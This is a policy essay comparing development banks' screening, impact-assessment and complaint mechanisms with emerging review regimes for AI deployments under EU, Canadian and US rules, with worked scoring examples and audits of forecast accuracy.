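# Development banks' impact assessments and complaint mechanisms: lessons for reviewing AI deployments

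## How development banks review projects, and how AI review resembles it

Development banks are lenders that governments own jointly. They finance roads, dams, power lines, schools and farms, mostly in poorer countries. The best known, the World Bank, began by financing the rebuilding of Europe after the Second World War. Development banks' projects can harm people who never asked for them, for example, when a reservoir floods farmland or a new road goes through somebody's house. Since the 1980s the World Bank has had safeguard policies, binding rules on avoiding, reducing and compensating for environmental and social harm, and other development banks have adopted similar ones. Since 1993 people who believe that a World Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to a body inside the bank that is separate from its management. Lorenzo (2025), in *The contribution of international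 financial institutions to international sustainable development law*, treats the policies and complaint bodies as one system, in which the complaint bodies interpret and enforce the policies.

Governments and companies now run comparable procedures for artificial intelligence. Before a benefits office uses software to score claims, or a company releases a new model, someone may have to examine who could be harmed and what to do about it. AI deployment review means any examination of an AI system's likely effects before people use it, along with any follow-up, whether or not a law requires it. Most of these procedures are only a few years old, and some of the most important do not apply yet. The banks have assessed projects for about forty years and handled complaints for about thirty. How much of that experience applies to AI depends a good deal on whether the parties in the two fields match.

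### The parties, and a project from proposal to complaint

A bank project has four parties. Bank management (the president and staff) prepares the loans, and a board of directors representing the member governments approves or rejects them. The client is the government or company that receives the money and carries out the project; a government client is also called a borrower. Affected people are those who bear the project's effects, whether or not they benefit from it. They do not sign the loan contract, which is between the bank and the client.

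Suppose that a government wants to widen a road on the edge of its capital, where several hundred families live and keep shops, and asks the World Bank for a loan. Bank staff first screen the proposal, classifying its risk as High, Substantial, Moderate or Low. They consider the project's type, location and size and, as Lorenzo notes, the borrower's capacity and commitment to manage the risks. The government then carries out the impact assessment, a study that predicts who and what the road will harm and sets out measures to prevent or repair that harm. At all the large development banks, the client does this assessment, so the party that wants the road also studies its effects. During the study, the government must publish information and consult the families. Some families will have to move, so the project involves involuntary resettlement, the loss of home, land or livelihood that people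 cannot refuse. The government must plan how to rehouse and compensate those who must move.

Staff then take the loan to the board. If the board approves it, the safeguard requirements become part of the loan contract and legally bind the government. Building starts, the government reports on its progress, and the bank supervises. A family whose compensation has not arrived can use the project-level grievance mechanism, a complaints channel that the government runs near the site. If that does not resolve the problem, the family can go to the bank's independent accountability mechanism (IAM), a complaints body separate from management. At the World Bank, this body has been the Inspection Panel. Two or more affected people may file a complaint with it, according to the World Bank's *The Inspection Panel* page.

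From there a complaint can take two routes. In dispute resolution, a mediator works with the complainants and the client and makes no finding of fault. In a compliance review, investigators examine whether the bank followed its own policies and whether a failure to do so contributed to the harm. They examine the bank's conduct even though it was the government that took the families' land. The investigators report to the board, and if they find noncompliance, management promises the board a set of measures, called the management action plan. Whether the families get a remedy (money, land, services, an apology, a change to the road) depends on what the plan contains and what the client will agree to do.

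### How the rules grew

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 was the first national law to require a study of environmental harm before a decision is made. A federal agency must write a detailed statement of the environmental effects, and of the alternatives, before it takes any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The duty is procedural, so an agency that has properly described the damage may still go ahead with the action.

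The World Bank adopted its first policy on involuntary resettlement in 1980 and its first general requirement for environmental assessment in 1989. That year the US Congress passed the Pelosi amendment, which bars the US director on the Bank's board from voting for a project with significant environmental effects unless the board has had an assessment for at least 120 days. The Bank thus adopted assessment partly under pressure from the United States, its largest shareholder, which already required such assessments at home.

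Outsiders had no formal way to hold the Bank to its policies until after protests over the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's 25th-anniversary history, a congressional subcommittee led by Representative Barney Frank heard from people whom Bank projects had harmed. It then threatened to cut off US money for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries unless the Bank made reforms, including creating an accountability body. In 1993, four of the Bank's directors proposed an in-house inspection unit, the law professor Daniel Bradlow proposed an ombudsman who would make non-binding recommendations, and environmental groups proposed an independent appeals commission.

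Directors worried about many frivolous complaints and interference with their own role. In September 1993, the board settled on a three-member panel that would hear complaints about the Bank's failure to follow its own rules. The panel would accept complaints only from groups of at least two people in the borrowing country, and it would report to the board. The directors dropped the word "independent" from its formal title. The World Bank Inspection Panel was still the first body of its kind at an international financial institution, and by 2018 there were 17 similar bodies elsewhere.

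The Panel covered the Bank's public-sector projects. In 1999 the World Bank Group created a second IAM, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), for its two private-sector arms: the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which lends to companies and buys shares in them, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investors against political risk. In 2006 the IFC issued its Performance Standards, eight requirements for its clients, which it revised in 2012. Commercial banks had already based the Equator Principles, a voluntary 2003 code for large project loans, on the IFC's earlier rules. Lorenzo cites that code as a sign that the World Bank's approach also influences how private lenders act. The Panel and the CAO operated in parallel until the World Bank Group merged its complaint bodies in 2026.

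### The Environmental and Social Framework

The World Bank's current safeguard policy is the Environmental and Social Framework (ESF). The board approved it on 4 August 2016, and it applies to investment projects that began on or after 1 October 2018. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), a plan by the Bank's own evaluators for the framework's first full evaluation, shows how it divides the work. One policy binds the Bank. Ten standards bind the borrower, and they cover:

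1. assessment and management of environmental and social risks
2. labor and working conditions
3. efficient use of resources, and pollution
4. community health and safety
5. land acquisition and involuntary resettlement
6. biodiversity and living natural resources
7. Indigenous peoples and, in sub-Saharan Africa, historically underserved traditional communities
8. cultural heritage
9. financial intermediaries, such as local banks that lend the money on
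10. stakeholder engagement and disclosure of information

The framework covers labor conditions, non-discrimination and the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples, among other matters, more fully than the older policies did. Much of the Bank's attention used to go to the period before approval, but under the ESF staff should reclassify risks and shift resources as a project proceeds. Borrowers may also propose to use parts of their own national rules in place of the Bank's procedures, provided the results are "materially consistent" with the ten standards.

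Lorenzo is wary of this flexibility because more room for professional judgment can widen gaps already in the standards. The largest gap is the lack of a clear commitment that projects will not contribute to human rights violations. The Asian Development Bank at least pledges not to finance projects that break the host country's social and environmental laws, including laws that carry out the country's international obligations. Lorenzo found no such pledge in the World Bank's framework.

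It is early to judge the ESF by its results. By July 2024 it covered 1,546 projects, but the Independent Evaluation Group counted only 593 that had been under implementation for more than three years. The effects of a dam or a resettlement can take a decade to appear, so most of the evidence on how safeguards perform comes from projects under the older policies.

### The idea of borrowing from environmental assessment

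The law scholar Andrew Selbst proposed in 2017 that before police forces adopt predictive software, they should write "algorithmic impact statements" modeled on the statements that the 1969 act requires. The AI Now Institute, then a research center at New York University, made the idea widely known with its 2018 report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. In it, Dillon Reisman and colleagues proposed that public agencies assess their own automated decision systems, tell the public about them, invite comments, give outside researchers access and let people challenge the results.

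In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Emanuel Moss and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society were more skeptical. They compared impact assessment in several fields, including the environment, and identified ten components that any such regime has to settle, such as who assesses, who may see the result, and to whom the assessor must answer. Their main warning was that an "impact" is something assessors have agreed to measure, and it can differ greatly from the harm people actually suffer. Bank projects offer a way to test this, because affected people have been filing complaints for three decades about projects that had already been assessed.

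### Who plays which part

In AI a developer builds a system, and a deployer puts it to use on or for people. Sometimes one company does both.

The first case is an agency that uses a purchased system to help decide who gets a benefit. The agency resembles the client because it wants the project, runs it and would naturally write the assessment. The developer is closer to a contractor. The claimants resemble the families along the road, since the agency knows who they are, they depend on its decision, and they cannot take their claim to a competitor. The bank's counterpart is harder to find, and Canada has the closest one. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system in the highest of four impact levels cannot operate without the approval of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending.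 In the European Union, a deployer must notify a market surveillance authority of its assessment but does not need its approval. US federal agencies largely approve their own use of AI.

The release of a general-purpose model fits the scheme less well. The developer writes the assessment, as a client would, and its leadership then decides on the release, as a bank's board would. Investors supply the money, but usually without anything like the safeguard clauses in a loan contract. A public regulator may step in later. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The affected people could be almost anyone, including victims of fraud or cyberattacks who have never used the model, so nobody can list them beforehand or invite them to a meeting.

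The bank record therefore supports fairly strong inferences about agencies that assess their own systems and hear complaints about them. The inferences are weaker where a bank's results depended on its power to withhold money, since few AI reviewers have that power. In one respect, the record may apply more directly to model developers than to regulators. A development bank exists to lend, so it is not a neutral inspector, and staff who object to a loan are objecting to their employer's business, much as a safety team does when it objects to a launch.

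### The main AI instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Content | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Bans some uses; sets duties for high-risk systems, including an assessment of fundamental-rights impact by certain deployers; sets separate duties for general-purpose models | Binding law, in stages: bans from February 2025, model duties from August 2025, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
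| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Departments complete and publish an impact assessment before they use a system to make or support an administrative decision | Binding government policy, not a statute; in effect since April 2019 |
| US budget office memo M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies test, assess and monitor "high-impact" AI and offer human review or appeal | Binding on federal agencies, which had until April 2026 to comply; no force over private companies |
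| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on how an organization assesses an AI system's impact and documents the result | Voluntary international standard |
| Frontier developers' safety frameworks | The developer names dangerous capabilities, tests for them and commits itself to protections | Voluntary in origin; California made publication a duty for large developers from January 2026 |

The high-risk rules of the AI Act were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement. The technical standards explaining how companies could comply were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, they had published only one, on quality management. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the rules to 2 December 2027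 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

A high-risk system that is already on the market or in service on those dates is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefits office that starts using a scoring system in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the high-risk duties apply.

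Article 27 contains the duty closest to a bank's impact assessment. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The 2026 amendments kept this duty but made it lighter by letting deployers refer to, or copy from, their data protection assessment where it already covers a point.

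Canada's directive has applied for longer. It applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers systems that they developed or bought after April 2020, or have significantly modified since. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial, which is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. The department that wants the system fills in the assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

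## Screening: which projects and systems get a full review

Banks and governments cannot study every proposal in depth, so they first sort proposals by risk. This screening determines how much study a proposal gets and who must approve it. If the risk rating is too low, the error is hard to correct later because the project gets little of the study that might reveal it.

### The banks' risk categories

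The World Bank's *Environmental Assessment* (1999) policy sorted projects into four categories. The policy still applies to projects that predate the Environmental and Social Framework (ESF), according to the Bank Information Center (2026), which monitors the Bank.

| Category | Expected harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Significant and sensitive, diverse or unprecedented; may reach beyond the site | Full assessment by experts with no tie to the project, including a comparison with not building it; at least two rounds of consultation |
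| B | Less serious, confined to the site, rarely irreversible | A narrower assessment, with consultation |
| C | Minimal or none | Nothing after screening |
| FI | The money goes through a financial intermediary, such as a local bank, to smaller projects that may cause harm | The intermediary screens each smaller project and checks that its borrower assesses it |

Under the World Bank procedure of the time, the team preparing a project chose its category after consulting the regional environmental unit. A large dam would normally fall into Category A, repairs to an existing road into Category B, and a teacher-training program into Category C.

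The ESF replaced the letters with the four risk levels. Because staff now also weigh the borrower's capacity, the same road can get a higher rating in a country with weak enforcement. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026) lists the criteria. Typical High Risk projects cause harm that is permanent, affects a large area or population, adds to harm from other sources, crosses borders, and is likely to be serious for health or the environment. A sensitive location, such as Indigenous land, or a reliance on unproven protective measures also counts toward a High rating. Substantial Risk projects cause harm that is mostly temporary or reversible, though reversing it may take a lot of time and money. Moderate Risk projects cause small, predictable harm that stays on the site, and Low Risk projects cause almost none.

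An environmental or social specialist on the project team recommends the rating. A manager who supervises such specialists must clear it, and the Bank's chief environmental and social standards officer settles disagreements. The same manager also clears the assessment documents and any later changes to them for High and Substantial projects, while the team's own specialist can do so for Moderate and Low projects. Of the 293 projects with ESF ratings in January 2020, the World Bank (2020) counted 13% as High, 37% as Substantial, 39% as Moderate and 11% as Low, so about half needed a manager's clearance for their documents.

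Staff are supposed to review the rating throughout the project. The specialist can move a project between Low and Moderate without clearance, but the manager must clear any change into, out of or between the top two levels, and the Bank must publish that change. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. The Independent Evaluation Group planned to examine reclassification in its evaluation of the ESF, but in 2024 it first had to build a usable database because the Bank's records were not ready for analysis.

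### Where bank screening failed

In 1999, World Bank staff assigned Category B to a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers within the Chinese province of Qinghai to an area where Tibetan and Mongolian people lived. The Inspection Panel concluded in 2000 that the plan belonged in Category A. China then withdrew its request for Bank money for the resettlement.

Of the 34 projects that the Panel had investigated by 2017, nine were in Category B, like Qinghai, according to *Lessons from the World Bank Inspection Panel on environmental assessment* (Castro de la Mata and Barlas, 2017). The two led the Panel and its secretariat. People had therefore filed serious complaints about projects for which the Bank had required only a partial assessment. These figures don't show how often the Bank rated projects wrongly, because complaints are not a random sample and a correctly rated project can still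 go wrong.

Loose criteria are part of the problem. Roggenbuck, who compared four public development banks for the campaign group CEE Bankwatch Network, found that they used words such as "significant" and "moderate" without saying how much harm each meant. The European Investment Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) relied heavily on lists of project types. The EBRD also kept a second, unpublished risk rating, which could be high even for a project publicly listed as Category B. At these banks, a project can also drop from high to moderate risk during appraisal because the client adopts protective measures, before anyone knows whether they work.

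A project can also look safer than it is when its boundary leaves out some of the people it affects. At Sardar Sarovar, the dam whose critics helped bring about the Inspection Panel, resettlement benefits were for people whose land the reservoir would flood. An independent review led by Bradford Morse reported in 1992 that the canals would also affect perhaps 140,000 farmers. Those farmers had no claim to the benefits, even though the dam was of little use for irrigation without the canals.

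Under the ESF, linked works that the Bank does not fund must still meet its standards if they pass three tests (World Bank 2022). The works must be directly and significantly related to the project, they must go ahead at the same time, and they must be necessary to the project and would not have been built without it. Even then, the standards apply only as far as the borrower controls or influences the works. A quarry that opens to supply the road in the earlier example would probably pass. A housing estate that a developer builds beside the new junction three years later would not, even if it displaces more families than the road did. The Asian Development Bank's rule is broader. *ADB Project Screening and Categorization* (2009) sets a project's category by its most sensitive component and counts "induced" impacts, so the likely growth around the junction could raise the road's own rating.

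When a development bank lends through an intermediary, it is further removed from any harm and relies on the intermediary to do the screening. In 2011 the IFC invested about $70 million in Ficohsa, a Honduran commercial bank. One of Ficohsa's large borrowers was Dinant, a palm oil company in a violent land conflict with farmers' groups. The CAO found in 2014 that Ficohsa lacked the capacity to apply the IFC's requirements, and that the IFC's own review had not been thorough enough to properly inform IFC management and the board of the risks. Whether the standards cover small loans at all is in dispute in a case about microfinance in Cambodia.

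The ESF's screening covers investment projects but not development policy loans, which support a government's budget in return for reforms, or Program-for-Results loans, which pay out as a government program meets its targets. Both have separate environmental and social provisions. A change in forest or mining law can affect far more land than a road does. The 1999 policy required an assessment for loans that supported reforms in a single sector, but the Bank ended that requirement in 2004, when it merged its reform loans into development policy lending.

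The best measurement of biased screening comes from these policy loans. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Managing Environmental and Social Risks in Development Policy Financing* (2015) compared the risks identified by Bank staff with experts' own judgments. Staff had identified environmental and social risks just over half as often as the experts, according to the watchdog Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank’s risk rating record for policy lending slammed by internal evaluator* (2016). Staff also called the same policy risky in some loans but not in others. The evaluators blamed pressure to deliver loans quickly, vague guidance, and the lack of any formal role for environmental and social specialists. The gap is probably smaller for investment projects, which do have such specialists. A year after the evaluation, the board approved the ESF, which still excluded policy loans.

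### The EU's list and its exemption

The EU AI Act starts from a list rather than a case-by-case rating. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as an elevator or many medical devices, or if it is such a product itself. It is also high-risk if it has a listed use in one of eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Because legislators wrote the list, a developer can't get hiring software removed from it by arguing that hiring software is generally harmless.

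Article 6(3) brings back some of the discretion. A developer may declare that its own system in a listed field is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
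- it prepares material for an assessment

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A tool that sorts incoming benefit forms by type could qualify, but one that scores each claimant's risk of fraud could not.

The developer must write down its reasons before it sells the system and show them to a national authority on request. The authority can overrule the developer afterward and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But nobody else has to approve the developer's rating before the sale, whereas at the World Bank a manager outside the project team clears every initial rating. The Qinghai and policy-loan evidence supports a fairly strong inference that some developers will rate their systems too low, since a high-risk label brings expense and delay. How many will is unknown, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

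Honest developers may also struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 the German industry initiative appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not clearly classify the other 40%. The draft changed before it became law, but the unclear cases came largely from the same kind of loose wording that Roggenbuck found at the banks.

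### High-impact uses and waivers in the United States

Under M-25-21, the US budget office's memo for federal agencies, an AI use is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses, including many in medicine, policing and public benefits, are high-impact, but can rebut the presumption in writing.

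An agency's chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the required safeguards for a particular use. The officer must first assess the risks and conclude in writing that the safeguard would make people less safe overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers, review them every year, report them to the budget office and publish a summary of each.

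The reporting gives outsiders something to check, whereas the EBRD does not publish its ratings. But the chief AI officers who grant waivers have a conflict of interest, much like a bank team that rates its own loan, because they also have the job of spreading AI through their agencies. The White House fact sheet announcing the memo describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". The second ground for a waiver is also broad enough to cover ordinary delay, if an officer is willing to call the delayed work critical.

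### Canada's score, worked through

Canada replaces most of the judgment with a scored questionnaire. The department's answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Its answers on consultation and protective measures add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

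Under the 2023 version of the directive, the levels bring these requirements, among others:

| Level | Outside expert review | Notice to the public | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | At least one expert | Notice and a published description | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
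| IV | At least two experts | Notice and a published description | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning system that helps manage the workload of employment insurance claims. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, which put the system in Level I, with no peer review or notice.

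A system closer to a threshold shows how much can depend on one answer. Suppose that a department wants software to help decide who gets a housing benefit, and that its answers produce these invented scores:

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 26 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **88** | **169** |
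| Consultations | 6 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 55 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **61** | **77** |

The mitigation score is 79.2% of the maximum, just short of the 80% needed for a deduction. The final score is therefore 88 out of 169, or 52%, which puts the system in Level III. Suppose the department changes one mitigation answer, perhaps by adding a record of who changed what in the system, and gains one point. The mitigation score rises to 62, or 80.5%, so the department deducts 15% of 88, or 13.2 points. The final score falls to 74.8, or 44%, which puts the system in Level II even though its effect on the family is the same. The system can now refuse a family's claim without a person making the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

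The deduction also raises the score at which a system reaches Level IV from about 129 points to about 150, so a department with good answers on mitigation can avoid needing the Treasury Board's approval for all but the most extreme cases. Protective measures can also lower a project's rating at the banks that Roggenbuck compared, but in Canada anyone can see exactly how much credit promised measures earn. To lower a system's level after carrying out the measures that level requires, the department must complete a new assessment.

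Missing information can also push the score down. The Government of Canada says that a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it means that unknown risks are scored as if they were low. World Bank staff who lack information must instead consider the usual risks for that type of project and judge how much the gaps matter. Canada could adopt the same approach by giving unknown risks the highest score, which would also encourage departments to find the missing information.

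The department completes the questionnaire early in the design and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final version. The Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance and may ask for evidence, but they do not routinely set the score. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, noted that Canada's tool relies on self-assessment, as do similar ones from Dubai and Ghana. No study seems to have had outsiders rescore Canadian systems, as the Bank's evaluators did with policy loans. Some systems may never have received a score. A register that Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published in 2024 listed 303 automated tools in the federal government, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools were probably outside the directive, because they made no decisions about people or predated it, so the gap is not a count of violations.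 But it is large enough that the directive's coverage deserves as much attention as its scoring formula.

### Linked systems, resold models and exempt uses

The same boundary problem arises when an AI system makes only part of a decision. For example, an agency might use a tool to rank benefit claims for investigation but leave the final decision to an officer. Canada's rules cover the ranking tool if it contributes to the decision, which avoids the banks' mistake. Under M-25-21, the agency can argue that the principal basis for a refusal is the officer's judgment rather than the ranking. An agency could make a similar argument under the EU exemption for preparatory tasks, but systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which rules out the argument in many of the most important cases.

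Developers of general-purpose models face the problem that the IFC had with Ficohsa. A developer sells access to thousands of businesses, and the harm depends on what each business does with the model. Under the EU Act, a business that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the developer's duties for that use, including the screening, whether or not it has the skills. A local bank has the same responsibility under Category FI. The comparison is looser here because the IFC could have examined Ficohsa's largest borrowers before it invested, while a developer cannot interview every customer. But a developer can set conditions of use and check its largest customers for signs of high-risk uses, which is roughly what the IFC failed to do with Ficohsa's borrowers.

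Like the ESF, the AI rules exclude whole classes of activity. The EU Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. An agency does not have to screen these systems under these rules, so it needs no waiver or favorable score.

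## The impact assessment: who writes it and whether its predictions hold

After screening, a project that could do serious harm needs a full environmental and social impact assessment. For a large dam or motorway, the assessment can run to more than a thousand pages, most written by consultants the client has hired. Bank staff and the board rely on it to decide whether to lend and on what conditions.

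### From scope to budget

For the road on the edge of the capital, the consultants first define the scope, which is the effects, area and period they will study. If they study only a strip 50 meters wide on each side of the road, they will cover noise and dust at the nearest houses but miss the trucks that carry stone through a village ten kilometers away.

They then describe the baseline, the conditions that would exist without the project. They count houses and shops, test wells, measure noise and ask families about their incomes. Some of these conditions may already be changing. If traffic would have grown by a fifth anyway, only the growth beyond that is due to the new road.

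Next they compare alternatives, such as another route, a narrower road, a bus lane or no road. By then the client's engineers have often chosen the route, so the comparison can turn into a defense of it. In January 2024 the complaints body of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development reported on a stretch of motorway near Mostar, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. According to Roggenbuck, it found that the project had breached the bank's standards on considering alternatives and on impact assessment, and that nobody had dealt with significant harm to people who had returned to the area after the war.

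The consultants then predict how the project will change the baseline. Much of this is judgment, but some effects follow a formula. Doubling the traffic raises its noise by 10 × log₁₀(2), or 3 decibels, and halving the distance from road to house adds about 3 more. A house with 62 decibels today would have 68. The World Bank Group's guidelines for homes allow 55 decibels by day or a rise of at most 3 above the existing level, so the road would exceed both limits. The formula is reliable, but the traffic forecast may not be. If traffic triples instead of doubling, it adds 4.8 decibels instead of 3.

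For each harm, the client must work through the mitigation hierarchy, an order of preference among remedies:

| Step | Example on the road |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Shift the route away from a row of houses |
| Reduce | Build a noise barrier and stop work at night |
| Restore | Replant the slopes and repair wells that construction has damaged |
| Compensate | Pay shopkeepers for lost trade, or plant woodland elsewhere to replace what the road destroys |

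The Environmental and Social Framework requires the client to compensate for significant harm that remains after the earlier steps, but only where compensation is technically and financially feasible. A measure against one harm can cause another. A barrier that cuts the noise by 8 decibels would make the house quieter than it is now, but it would also keep customers away from the shops behind it.

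Finally, a management plan turns the measures into tasks, each with a responsible party, a deadline, an indicator and a budget. For example, the plan might give the contractor six months and $400,000 to build the barrier, then require noise readings at ten houses. The budget matters because contractors price and build what is in their contract, so if nobody has set aside money for the barrier, the families will probably not get one.

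### Consultants who depend on the client

The World Bank requires independent specialists to assess its riskiest projects, but the client chooses and pays them. The client also writes the terms of reference, sets the deadline and comments on the drafts. A consultant who wants the next contract has a reason to accommodate the client, and can do that without lying. In *Environmental impact assessment*, a paper on studies of aquatic life, Lincoln Smith (1991) listed the cost of the proposal and "the attitude of the proponent" among the influences on how scientists design a study.

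There is a good experiment on pollution audits, though none seems to have been done on impact assessments themselves. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. Those plants were assigned an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

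A bank's specialists read an assessment before they clear it, which may keep consultants more honest than the Gujarat auditors were. But an overly optimistic prediction about something eight years away is harder to expose than a false measurement. The experiment is strong evidence that letting people choose and pay their own examiner distorts the result, though only rough evidence of how much it distorts an impact assessment.

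### Studies that went back to check

Researchers can return years later and compare the predictions with what happened, but they have seldom done so. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, counts only "a handful of studies" that make such comparisons.

The political scientist Paul Culhane published one of the most careful audits of such predictions in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). He drew a random sample of 150 US environmental impact statements from 1974 to 1978 and picked 29 whose proposals had gone ahead, including dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing estates. These 29 contained 1,105 forecasts. Culhane's team checked 239 impacts against agency records, documents and interviews, and found adequate numerical data for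 only 53%.

Of the 239 forecasts, 65 (27%) were close to the outcome and only 15 (6%) plainly contradicted it. Another 64 were right only because they were vague. For example, the statement on a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, predicted that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new children, which would have been true whether enrollment fell or doubled. Most of the others got the size of an effect wrong or predicted an effect that nobody could detect. Fewer than a quarter of all the forecasts contained a number, and only one of the 1,105 gave a numerical probability.

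Some of the predictions that clearly failed had been stated with great confidence. The impact statement for Newington Forest, a subdivision in Virginia next to a police firing range, said that bullets could not overshoot the range. In April 1983, a few dozen bullets hit houses and yards. In Massachusetts, the Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a harbor channel by predicting that larger tankers would use it. The number of large ships fell instead, because the power station they had supplied closed.

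Culhane also rated accuracy on a four-point scale, and the average forecast scored 2.80. Promises of protective measures scored highest, at 3.28, although many of these ratings show only that the agency did what it had promised, not that the measure worked. Forecasts about controversial impacts, which are usually the ones affected people have objected to, scored lowest, at 2.29.

Ralf Buckley (1991) found that quantified, testable predictions about important impacts in Australian impact assessments were on average 44% accurate. The average was 33% where the harm turned out worse than predicted and 53% elsewhere. These figures average how close each prediction came to the actual impact, so a prediction that missed by half still adds to them. *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that the predictions were less than 50% accurate,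 which is easy to misread as meaning that most were wrong. Buckley found adequate monitoring data for only about 3% of the impact statements, mostly those for large industrial projects, so the accuracy of the rest is unknown.

A British audit from 2000 gives a more favorable result. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covers 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could check 488 of them and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. Of all 865 predictions, they judged 44% accurate or nearly accurate and 12% inaccurate, and could not check the other 44%. The three audits used different criteria, so their percentages should not be ranked. In all three, a large share of the predictions were too vague or too poorly monitored to check.

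Predictions about what is present tend to be more accurate than predictions about what will change. Ten years after the assessment for the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia, Read found in *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (1994) that it had listed over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species since recorded there. It did less well on mammals, whose populations were sparse and erratic. Predicting how animals will respond to a project is much harder, and Lincoln Smith found that scientists studying aquatic life mostly had to do so without ever testing their predictions afterward.

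How much this matters depends on what an assessment is for. If it is meant to calculate the best option, predictions this loose are not good enough. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) describe that view and the criticism that it ignores the politics of real decisions. They still credit assessment with forcing a "hard look" at a project's effects and helping the parties to coordinate. Culhane similarly concluded that the main benefit of the US law had been to expose agencies' plans to outsiders, which has little to do with how many numbers a statement contains. On that view, the sentence about school places was sensible. But the benefit depends on outsiders seeing the document in time to object.

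### The social effects that assessments miss

By 2017, the World Bank's Inspection Panel had investigated 34 projects, and problems with environmental assessment came up in 29 of them. According to Castro de la Mata and Barlas, assessments often concentrated on the natural environment and overlooked changes in land use, livelihoods and who controls resources. The complaints show that an assessment can miss a project's most serious effect, but we can't tell from them how common this is.

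The best-known example is a road project in Uganda. Construction brought in many male workers, and local people complained that some of the workers had sexually abused girls. The Bank canceled its funding in 2015. After the Panel's investigation, the Bank issued guidance on the risks of an influx of workers and set up a task force on gender-based violence. The danger came mainly from who would be living beside the site for two or three years, which an engineer or an ecologist is unlikely to study unless the assessment's scope includes it.

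Impact assessments can leave out human rights in the same way. The four public development banks that Roggenbuck compared, including the IFC, do not require a separate human rights assessment even when their own tools indicate a high risk of violations. They expect the client to cover human rights in the ordinary assessment.

### What AI assessments contain

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to record the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups will be affected and what the risks to them are. The deployer must also describe its arrangements for oversight and complaints, and what it will do if harm occurs. It may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the developer, but must update the assessment when any of these points changes.

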